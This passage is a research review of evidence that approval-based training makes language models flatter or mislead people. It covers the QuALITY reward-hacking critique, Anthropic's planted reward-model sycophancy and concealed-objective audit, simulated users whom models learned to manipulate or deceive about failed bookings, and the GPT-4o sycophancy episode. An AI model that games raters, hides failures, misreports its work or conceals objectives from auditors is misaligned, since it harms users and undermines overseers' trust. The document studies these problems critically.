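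In most cases, the model couldn't determine the answer and the judge couldn't check it, so the model could raise its reward mainly by arguing more convincingly. The original paper mentioned neither the missing passages nor the cuts. It described its method as a standard form of RLHF, in contrast to studies that set out to produce misleading models. Chandna and colleagues consider both problems major bugs and expect that they exaggerated the effect the study measured.

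The programming task had milder problems of the same kind. The code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This limit might have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result, but they did not retrain the programming model.

### Repairing the reading experiment

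They did retrain the reading model, using the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Because Llama 2 can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, they switched to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the model reason before answering, whereas the original setup had it answer first and then argue for its answer. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

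They then took the passages away from the reward model again and shortened the ones the new model received, while keeping their other changes.

| Training run | Passages | Model and prompts | Accuracy | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for the model, withheld from the reward model | Llama 2, original prompts | About 52% → about 50% | Yes |
| Repaired | Complete for both | Llama 3.1, new prompts | 49% → 72% | No |
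| Cuts restored | Shortened for the model, withheld from the reward model | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Stayed near chance | No |

The passages account for the very large difference between the repaired run and the run with restored cuts. With the full text, the model learned to find correct answers, even though its reward came from a general model of human preferences not built for this task. This is good evidence that approval training can reward honest work when the model can do the work and the evaluator can check it.

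Reward hacking, which the critics define here as rising reward with falling accuracy, disappeared in both new runs, even the one where they took the passages out again. The missing passages therefore can't be its only cause. The critics' summary conflicts with this result by attributing the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. Something about the newer model or the new prompts also made a difference. The critics didn't test these two changes separately, but they point out that the original finding looks fragile either way.

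However, the critics' definition of reward hacking makes the run with restored cuts hard to interpret. In the original run, accuracy fell by only about two points, from just above chance to roughly chance. In the new run it stayed near chance, while the reward model's scores apparently still rose. Only the original run counts as reward hacking by this definition, but both results are what one would expect from a model that keeps guessing and gets better at defending its guesses. Accuracy alone can't show whether the arguments for wrong answers became more convincing. People would have to judge them, and the critics did not repeat the human part of the study.

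The new prompts may also have discouraged invented evidence. They told the model that a checker would mark any quotation that didn't match the passage, and told the reward model not to trust those quotations. Fabricating quotations was one of the trained model's most effective tactics in the original experiment. If the checking still worked when the passages were cut, the reward model had some information about truth that the original reward model lacked.

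The critics acknowledge that they reran only one of the three settings and lacked the computing budget for further comparisons, since each run occupied eight graphics processors for about three days. They also accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. But they doubt that this experiment shows how much standard training on annotators' ratings makes models mislead people in practice.

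### The original researchers' reply

The original researchers replied in the version of the critique posted in December 2025. They called the flaws in the reward models an intrinsic part of their design but considered the misleading behaviour unintended, because they had not prompted the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They argued that otherwise any hackable reward, including an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences, would count as an attempt to produce misbehaviour.

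They also defended the setup as realistic. They wrote that popular reinforcement learning software commonly truncates long inputs, and that leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts but many others may not. They had withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate real supervision, in which people don't have time to check a long article against every answer.

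The second argument is somewhat persuasive. The human evaluators in the study had the whole passage but too little time to read it, and a reward model without the passage roughly imitates someone in that position. But a person with three minutes can still look up a quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. The evaluators in the earlier study, whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model, didn't have the entire passage either, but they had a tool that verified quotations, and some of them heard a debate between two sides.

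The reply is less convincing about the shortened passages. Withholding information from a reward model simulates a limited evaluator, but shortening the text handicaps the model that has to answer the question. A company that trained a model on questions it usually couldn't answer would get poor results, whoever judged the answers. Truncation may be common in practice, but readers of the original paper couldn't have known that this experiment used it.

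### Where persuasion pays

The dispute suggests a narrower version of the exploitation premise, in which models learn to persuade mainly where the evaluator cannot tell truth from error. The theory gives some reason to expect this, since answers that look the same to an evaluator earn the same approval. In the repaired reading experiment, training improved accuracy by 23 points when the reward model had the evidence, but accuracy did not improve when neither the model nor the reward model had the evidence.

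But the run with restored cuts gives the narrower premise only weak support. It shows that a model without the necessary information doesn't learn to be right, which is unsurprising. To support the premise, it would also have to show that the model learned to mislead, and by the critics' own measure the model did not. Their measure might have missed this, but that possibility isn't evidence that the model learned to mislead.

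The programming task is better evidence. Its evaluators could run the code, and before the training they reached the right verdict more than two-thirds of the time, so they could tell good programs from bad ones to some extent. Training the model still made them much worse at it. The training reward did not distinguish a correct program from one that merely passed the two easiest tests. The model's wrong programs also often passed tests that evaluators wrote themselves, which the model had never encountered, presumably because people also tend to write easy tests.

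A model can therefore exploit even a partly informed evaluator if the reward fails to penalize a kind of error that people also tend to miss. In this task, the control trained on correctness suggests that developers could remove the problem by using the full set of tests, but many real tasks have no such tests.

Neither version of the reading experiment tests a model that has more information than its evaluators, which is the case that matters most for the general argument. In the original training, the model had a small part of each passage, and the people who later judged it had the whole passage. In the repaired training, the model and the reward model both had the whole passage. A more direct test would give the full passage to the model but not the evaluator. The model could then find the right answer, but its reward would still depend on how convincing it was. If it still mostly gave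 the right answer, that would support the hope that honesty is the easier strategy to learn. If it learned to argue for whichever answer sounded better, the exploitation premise would have much stronger support than it has from QuALITY.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some support from a different task. It compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of responses with the evaluator's top rating rose to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, unverified claims increased by 55.6%, and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, increased by 57.8%. But an increase in unsupported claims does not show that more people believed something false. And because the ratings were meant to measure user satisfaction, the experiment is not a clean test of annotator feedback.

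### A motive planted on purpose

All of these results could occur without any intent to mislead. The reading model may have repeated whatever style of argument earned high scores, without representing the evaluator. Wen and colleagues tried to identify wrong programs from their model's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on theirs. Their model may have encoded which programs were wrong in a way the method couldn't detect, or it may not have encoded this at all.

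To study the motive for misleading raters separately, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, set out to train a model that does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows that users don't want it. They call this reward-model sycophancy. It is closer to fooling raters than to ordinary sycophancy, because the model is pleasing the scoring system and needn't agree with the user.

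Researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is unsuitable, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They generated about 520,000 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, that discussed these errors as the findings of a fictional Oxford study. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents, so that it learned about the errors as it would learn facts from ordinary training text.

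Next they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example responses and then with reinforcement learning. They held out the other five and removed any example in which one of these could have applied. The held-out errors included a supposed preference for Spanish answers that mention a colour and another for poems followed by rhyming text about the task itself.

| Stage | Exploits the 47 trained errors | Exploits the 5 held-out errors |
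|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example responses | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The percentages include only responses in which an error could have applied. They start above zero because a model sometimes puts chocolate in a recipe for ordinary reasons. In this run, the documents alone changed behaviour very little. Once training rewarded the model for exploiting some errors, the model also began to exploit errors it had only read about.

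The held-out rate more than doubled, which 47 separate habits would not explain. Two further checks support the idea that the model had learned something more general. When the researchers skipped the documents, the model showed much less of this behaviour, so its knowledge of the errors was important. They also gave the finished model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered reward-model error, and asked about an unrelated article. The model tended to exploit the new error in its answer. It was less likely to exploit the preferences of other judges, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, when the article described those instead, so it had not merely become more suggestible.

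These test situations differ from those in training, which is necessary for testing claims about motives. Marks and colleagues define an objective by consistent behaviour across new situations and don't require the model to represent it internally. Their result is therefore evidence that the model has a motive in this practical sense, but doesn't show that it has anything like a felt desire for approval.

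The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the objective, one of them after a single researcher had worked on it for 90 minutes. All three found the invented documents. The fourth team could only query the model and failed. These results are encouraging for audits by developers, but the documents made the task easier than it would probably be in practice because, as the researchers acknowledge, real training data may never state a model's objective.

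The same documents describe a design that limits what the study shows about ordinary RLHF. The researchers told the model which errors to exploit, and they produced the example responses by instructing a version of the model to maximise its reward-model score. For reinforcement learning, they used only a simulated reward because real reward models penalise these responses. The simulated reward favoured the 47 errors chosen for training and ignored the five held-out ones. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI models need stronger evidence before they can support important safety decisions. Fluri, who helped re-examine the reading experiment, is a co-author of that paper.

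The Anthropic study establishes that a motive of this kind can generalize once a model has it. Commercial models also encounter descriptions of evaluators' mistakes in the published research in their training data, and preference training may reward them for exploiting some of those mistakes. The experiment leaves open whether these much weaker influences can produce the same motive, because the researchers planted it.

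## Training on users' own ratings

Companies can also train a chatbot on ratings from the people who use it, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its replies. These ratings cost almost nothing. They also have advantages over annotators' ratings, because a user knows what she wanted and can often tell whether the script ran or the recipe suited her. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

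Users who rate answers to their own prompts often hold the beliefs that those answers confirm or correct. This is the basis of the conjecture that training on their ratings will produce more sycophantic models. Users also want something from the exchange, perhaps reassurance or a booked flight, and will like an answer that seems to provide it. They usually rate the answer before acting on its advice.

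The model also has more information about a user than about an annotator. It normally has none about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. A user reveals a good deal about herself in her messages, and some chatbots store notes about her from earlier conversations. An annotator who chats with the model and rates its replies as she goes is in much the same position as a user.

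### Four kinds of simulated conversation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might do with this information. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been through safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, a second language model played the user in conversations with the model and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the top sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the model on these labels, and repeated the process with the updated model.

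| Conversation | What the simulated user rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the desire, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Replies that didn't mention an error in the booking tool | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on a risky step | Conversations after the user had taken the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
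| Politics | Agreement with the user's implied view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction said she was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. The booking conversations closely resemble the theoretical example of the agent that hides a failed software installation, because the user couldn't see the tool's error message.

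The starting model gave almost no harmful replies except in some conversations about risky steps, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies stayed rare for only a few rounds of training. Similar changes occurred in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### When only a few users reward manipulation

Most people in a therapy-like conversation would probably not rate a chatbot highly for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. The "gameable" users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, and its notes described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded sound advice, and the notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others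 appropriate advice.

Such a small group can matter if the model can tell who belongs to it. Suppose that encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by *a* and lowers anyone else's by *b*. If the model treats everyone alike and 2% of users are gameable, encouragement raises the average rating only if *a* is more than 49 times *b*. If the model can tell the groups apart, encouraging only the gameable users raises the average rating however few of them there are. When the model is unsure about a user, encouraging her raises the expected rating if the probability that she is gameable exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is one half when *a* and *b* are equal.

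A developer who checks only the average reward gap could easily miss this. If the gap is +1 for 2% of users and −1 for everyone else, the average is −0.96, which looks like a strong preference for honest advice, but training would still increase sycophancy toward the 2%.

The model learned to treat gameable users differently even when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only clue in the notes was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during a short conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. These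 rates would probably change if fewer users were gameable, because the model would need stronger evidence that a user was gameable before encouragement raised its expected rating.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. The safety data did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

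They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

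In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this even though it had access to the tool's error and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. A filter changes what earns reward, so a model can learn to exploit the filter's mistakes as well as the user's. But the filter here was GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, and a stronger one might have recognised the tactic.

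Public tests detected little of the damage. The researchers used a test for toxic language and two of the sycophancy tests that Anthropic had run on five assistants in 2023. Scores often barely changed after training, and when only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores were no different from the starting model's. A language model could recognise the blatant cases when it read conversations like those used in training, but outside evaluators would not normally have access to such conversations.

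The trained models' reasoning provides a little evidence about their motives. When the researchers asked one model to write out private reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it reasoned that a man needed methamphetamine to keep his job. But they also told the model in the prompt to keep questioning its goals until it reached the "root" of its motivation, which may have produced some of these justifications. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The evidence that the behaviour can generalize is somewhat stronger, because a model trained only to give advice on risky steps also consistently lied about bookings.

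### The limits of simulated users

The simulated users behaved as the researchers instructed, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward manipulation. Some of the situations were also contrived. The booking tool always failed, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest trying again, so the model could offer little help if it was honest. Users who took a risky step always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, and say they wanted to show that manipulation could emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it is.

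They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because only a small minority of real users would need to rate this way. The argument is reasonable, but real users leave few ratings and also differ in many ways unrelated to how they rate. The model would have to find the relevant differences among all the others. This was much easier in the simulation, where every conversation was rated and users' traits divided them neatly into two groups.

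Williams and colleagues did not test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They cited as support the study of people judging reading answers and programs, which had found similar effects. Micah Carroll, one of the Williams paper's two lead authors, later helped discover the missing passages in that study's reading experiment, so the study now offers weaker support. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, he and his co-authors still wrote that incentives to mislead people had affected deployed products, and attributed those cases to training on user feedback.

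### Hearts from real users

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model using reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot, who could add a heart to a reply but did so for only about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They then gave three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to separate groups of users. The versions differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in training.

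| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. A reward model trained on annotators' comparisons produced the helpfulness score. At the higher weight, the trained model wrote more cheerfully and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still talking.

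The goodbyes resulted from a misleading correlation in the data. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, although users may have been reacting to the whole conversation. The reward model therefore mispredicted what users approve of, whereas the general argument is mainly about users approving of the wrong things. The study also didn't measure whether the model endorsed more false beliefs.

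Unlike the simulations, it measured the effect of placing different weights on real users' reactions. The researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes at the lower weight and found that varying the weights effectively limited the problem, but they wrote that how to prevent it completely remained an open question.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, later the same week, in much more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

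OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

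Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees told them that users preferred the version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about its sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its own account that the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

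Users began complaining immediately. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try updates early. It also said it would block a release over problems with honesty or personality, even if the A/B tests looked good.

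OpenAI established that the update was more sycophantic, that its training included the new signal, and that the company's tests had failed to stop the release. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative. It believed that the combined changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account includes results from training the model without the new signal, which would have been the most direct test.

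Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams found the cause was too much weight on conversations that users had liked. That fits the company's explanation but adds no measurements. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI first wrote that thumbs ratings already helped to teach its models, but later called the reward signal based on them an addition. The ratings may have influenced training in some other way before they became a direct reward.

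### A prediction fulfilled or a weighting mistake

One can read the episode as the argument's prediction coming true in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it using Cotra's 2021 phrase about models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. Nothing in the episode shows that the model had such a motive, but its behaviour matches the prediction: ratings that sometimes favoured agreement went into the reward, and the resulting model flattered people more.

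Users' approval also influenced which version OpenAI released. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its engineers made many candidates, narrowed them down by scores on intelligence and safety, and tried the remaining few on users in an A/B test. Choosing the users' favourite works like best-of-N selection, but among whole models instead of single answers. It adds optimization pressure in the same direction as the new reward, so the test was poorly suited to catching flattery that users enjoyed.

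The opposing view is that OpenAI gave too much weight to one useful but biased signal, noticed the result and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said another reward signal had been restraining sycophancy until the update weakened that signal. Meta's experiment also shows that the side effects of user feedback can depend heavily on its weight. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, was less confident that a better weight would be enough. He thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

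Withdrawing the update within days only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG. Altman, its chief executive, had publicly called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GG remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which validated users less.

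The weighting explanation accounts for the sudden change better than the claim that approval training must produce flattery, because OpenAI had trained earlier versions of the same model with less severe results. But the episode is good evidence that users' ratings can reward sycophancy, and that a company can miss it when the same people's preferences guide both training and release. It offers almost no support for the widening premise, because nobody needed superhuman judgement to see the problem when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

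The flattery was easy to catch because it was obvious. OpenAI's most vocal users complained, although its test users had liked the same version. The two groups may have been different people, or people may enjoy individual compliments but dislike a constant stream of them. Public complaints would be a much less reliable warning if a model flattered only the small group who welcomed it, as in the simulated therapy conversations.

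### Ratings over a longer period

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could correct for compliments that people enjoy at first and later find tiresome. It would help much less if the company measured satisfaction by whether people came back, because users returned to HH more often. In the experiments on personal advice, people also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

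Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he circulated a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That goal doesn't show which signals OpenAI used to train its models.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025 to play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. Even so, the main reward came from trained annotators, because the researchers found users' behaviour too noisy. They ended up using predictions of whether someone would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to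 select training examples.

Meta asked annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, so their rankings differed from ordinary annotator feedback. Meta also tested each new version on real users, and seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. It monitored characteristics including preachiness, unnecessary refusals and positive sentiment, but the researchers list no measure of sycophancy.

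Version 12 of Meta's model showed the effect of optimizing a reward model too hard. For replies to real users' messages, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. But on internal test conversations it scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, and when Meta released version 12, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The researchers then set a limit of 65% for later versions, with 60% as the ideal, and engagement rose again. That limit guards against a reward model that wrongly predicts what people will find engaging, but it offers much less protection when the model correctly predicts that they will find flattery engaging.

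## Whether larger and newer models are more sycophantic

Approval training can lead a chatbot of any ability to flatter people. But if the widening premise is right, a larger model should be more sycophantic than a smaller one with the same training, or better at passing off bad work as good. Researchers began looking for this trend in 2022, and two early tests had opposite results.

### Early tests of model size

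In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) measured how often Anthropic's models sided with their users' opinions. In each prompt, a user revealed a view and then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or natural language processing research. One question was whether most recent research on open-ended text generation was on the wrong track.

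In tests by Perez and colleagues, larger models were sycophantic much more often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with no RLHF were about as sycophantic as the rest. The researchers called sycophancy in models without RLHF "worrying yet perhaps expected", because internet text contains many conversations between people who already agree. Larger models predict such text better, so their extra agreement may have been better imitation. Since the trend appears without any approval training, it is weak evidence that approval training makes models more sycophantic as they grow.

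The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist was startled by the reported sycophancy in base models, since nothing in the prompt indicated that the assistant would share the user's opinions. In 2023, nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 agreed 53.5% of the time, while a model that ignored the user would score about 50%. Agreement did not rise with model size. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, later got 56.7% from the base version of GPT-4. Two of OpenAI's fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic, but the earlier text-davinci-001 was much less so.

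Readers suggested several reasons for the conflict, but most of them didn't explain it. The two tests had scored answers differently. If a model gives the agreeable option a 51% probability on every question, averaging the probabilities gives a score of 51%, but counting how often that option is the likelier one gives 100%. Nostalgebraist tried both methods and got very similar results. Ending the prompt with the words Anthropic had used moved davinci up to 56.7% and davinci-002 down to 52.6%. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's "untrained" model had been trained on examples of a polite assistant, but Perez said it hadn't. The remaining possibility is that the companies' base models were trained on different text. One reader guessed that a base model will agree or disagree depending on which kind of website the prompt resembles.

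Newer work suggests that the two sides were treating several behaviours as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* covers 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model deferred to some extent to a claim in the prompt, and ranked sources of claims in the same order as its fine-tuned versions. Base models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint after further training did.

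That study also separates how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer, which matters when comparing models of different sizes. Suppose a user's false claim always adds 2 to the log-odds of the wrong answer. A model that was 70% sure of the right answer would then give the wrong one a probability of 76%, while a model that was 99% sure would give it only 7%. Both defer equally, but the better-informed model would appear far less sycophantic on an ordinary sycophancy test.

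### Overoptimization and the size of the reward model

Gao had already led the best-known study of how size affects training against an imperfect judge, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers replaced human evaluators with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

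The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy's score kept climbing. The fall is called overoptimization. To describe it, the researchers needed a measure of how far training had moved the language model, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers, where π is an answer's probability after training and π₀ its probability before. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, two formulas fit the gold score R:

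best-of-N selection: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the optimization pressure in earlier formulas. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how soon the improvement reverses. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) under best-of-N selection and at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) under reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the peak score is β times that distance.

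The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This extrapolation is smaller than the sample counts suggest, because the divergence for best-of-N is only ln N − (N − 1)/N. Sixty times as many samples increase *d*, the square root of that divergence, from about 2.4 to 3.2.

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Even a small change in β can matter a lot. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, when *d* is 2.7. If a larger proxy reduces β to 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79, when *d* is 4.5, so a developer could train much harder and get a better model.

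Some of the shortfall in the gold score doesn't mean the model is getting worse. If a proxy's score is the true score plus random noise with the same variance, then under simple assumptions each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of real improvement, however far training goes. Such noise therefore doesn't explain the observed decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to training that moves the model toward answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

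They also varied the size of the language model, which bears more directly on the widening premise. They trained models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a proxy with 12 million. The larger model started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster. It had 500 times as many parameters as the proxy, compared with 100 times for the smaller model, but it didn't benefit more from the proxy's errors. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

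This is the most direct early evidence against the widening premise, though it comes from only two sizes of language model. Later work partly supports it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons, but they did not identify an explicit law for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

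However, the experiment leaves out errors in the labels themselves, which the general argument is mostly about. The gold model is right by definition, so the proxy could err only by failing to copy it. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation and give the robot hand as an example of label errors. A larger proxy would copy those errors more closely.

The same limitation applies to a remedy the researchers analysed, collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model several times during optimization. If each of *k* rounds covers an equal part of the distance and obeys the same formula, the final gold score rises by β*d* ln *k*. In the first example above, four rounds would more than double the score at the old peak. The gain comes entirely from keeping the proxy close to the evaluator, so if the evaluator misjudges depth, the fresh ratings will contain the same error.

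Gao and colleagues also did not expect their models to actively manipulate the proxy, because the models were not capable enough. They warned that the trends might break when that changed, and models have since come closer to being that capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, over the course of training, the company's newest flagship model showed a slight increase in how often it reasoned about how someone would grade, reward or monitor it, though this varied by dataset. Thinking about a grader isn't the same as deceiving one, but these formulas describe the easier case of a model that never thinks about graders.

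### Developers' scores for newer models

Few published comparisons use the same sycophancy test across several generations of commercial models, so most recent evidence comes from the developers. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-check on a personal website, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1, and OpenAI reported a substantial improvement with GPT-5.

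A relative figure like this doesn't show how common the behaviour was, since a fall from 50% to 10% and a fall from 5% to 1% are both 80%. Still, Haiku is Anthropic's smallest class of model and Opus was then its largest. If all three models improved by similar proportions, the most likely explanation is that they shared a change in training and that size had only a minor effect.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had become slightly more common. A model can lower its sycophancy score by being harsher with everybody, including users who are right, so it is useful to measure excessive harshness too. Anthropic also judged its more capable recent Opus and Mythos models better aligned overall than Sonnet 5, the opposite of what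 a simple reading of the widening premise would suggest.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives no sycophancy result. The accompanying system card does compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of whether a model misleads its users about its own work, which is closer to rater-fooling. On coding tasks chosen to tempt the models into dishonesty, Sol misreported what it had done four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. Other tests also gave both models the same tasks:

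| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Milder misbehaviour in the same tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of an evaluation, same tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

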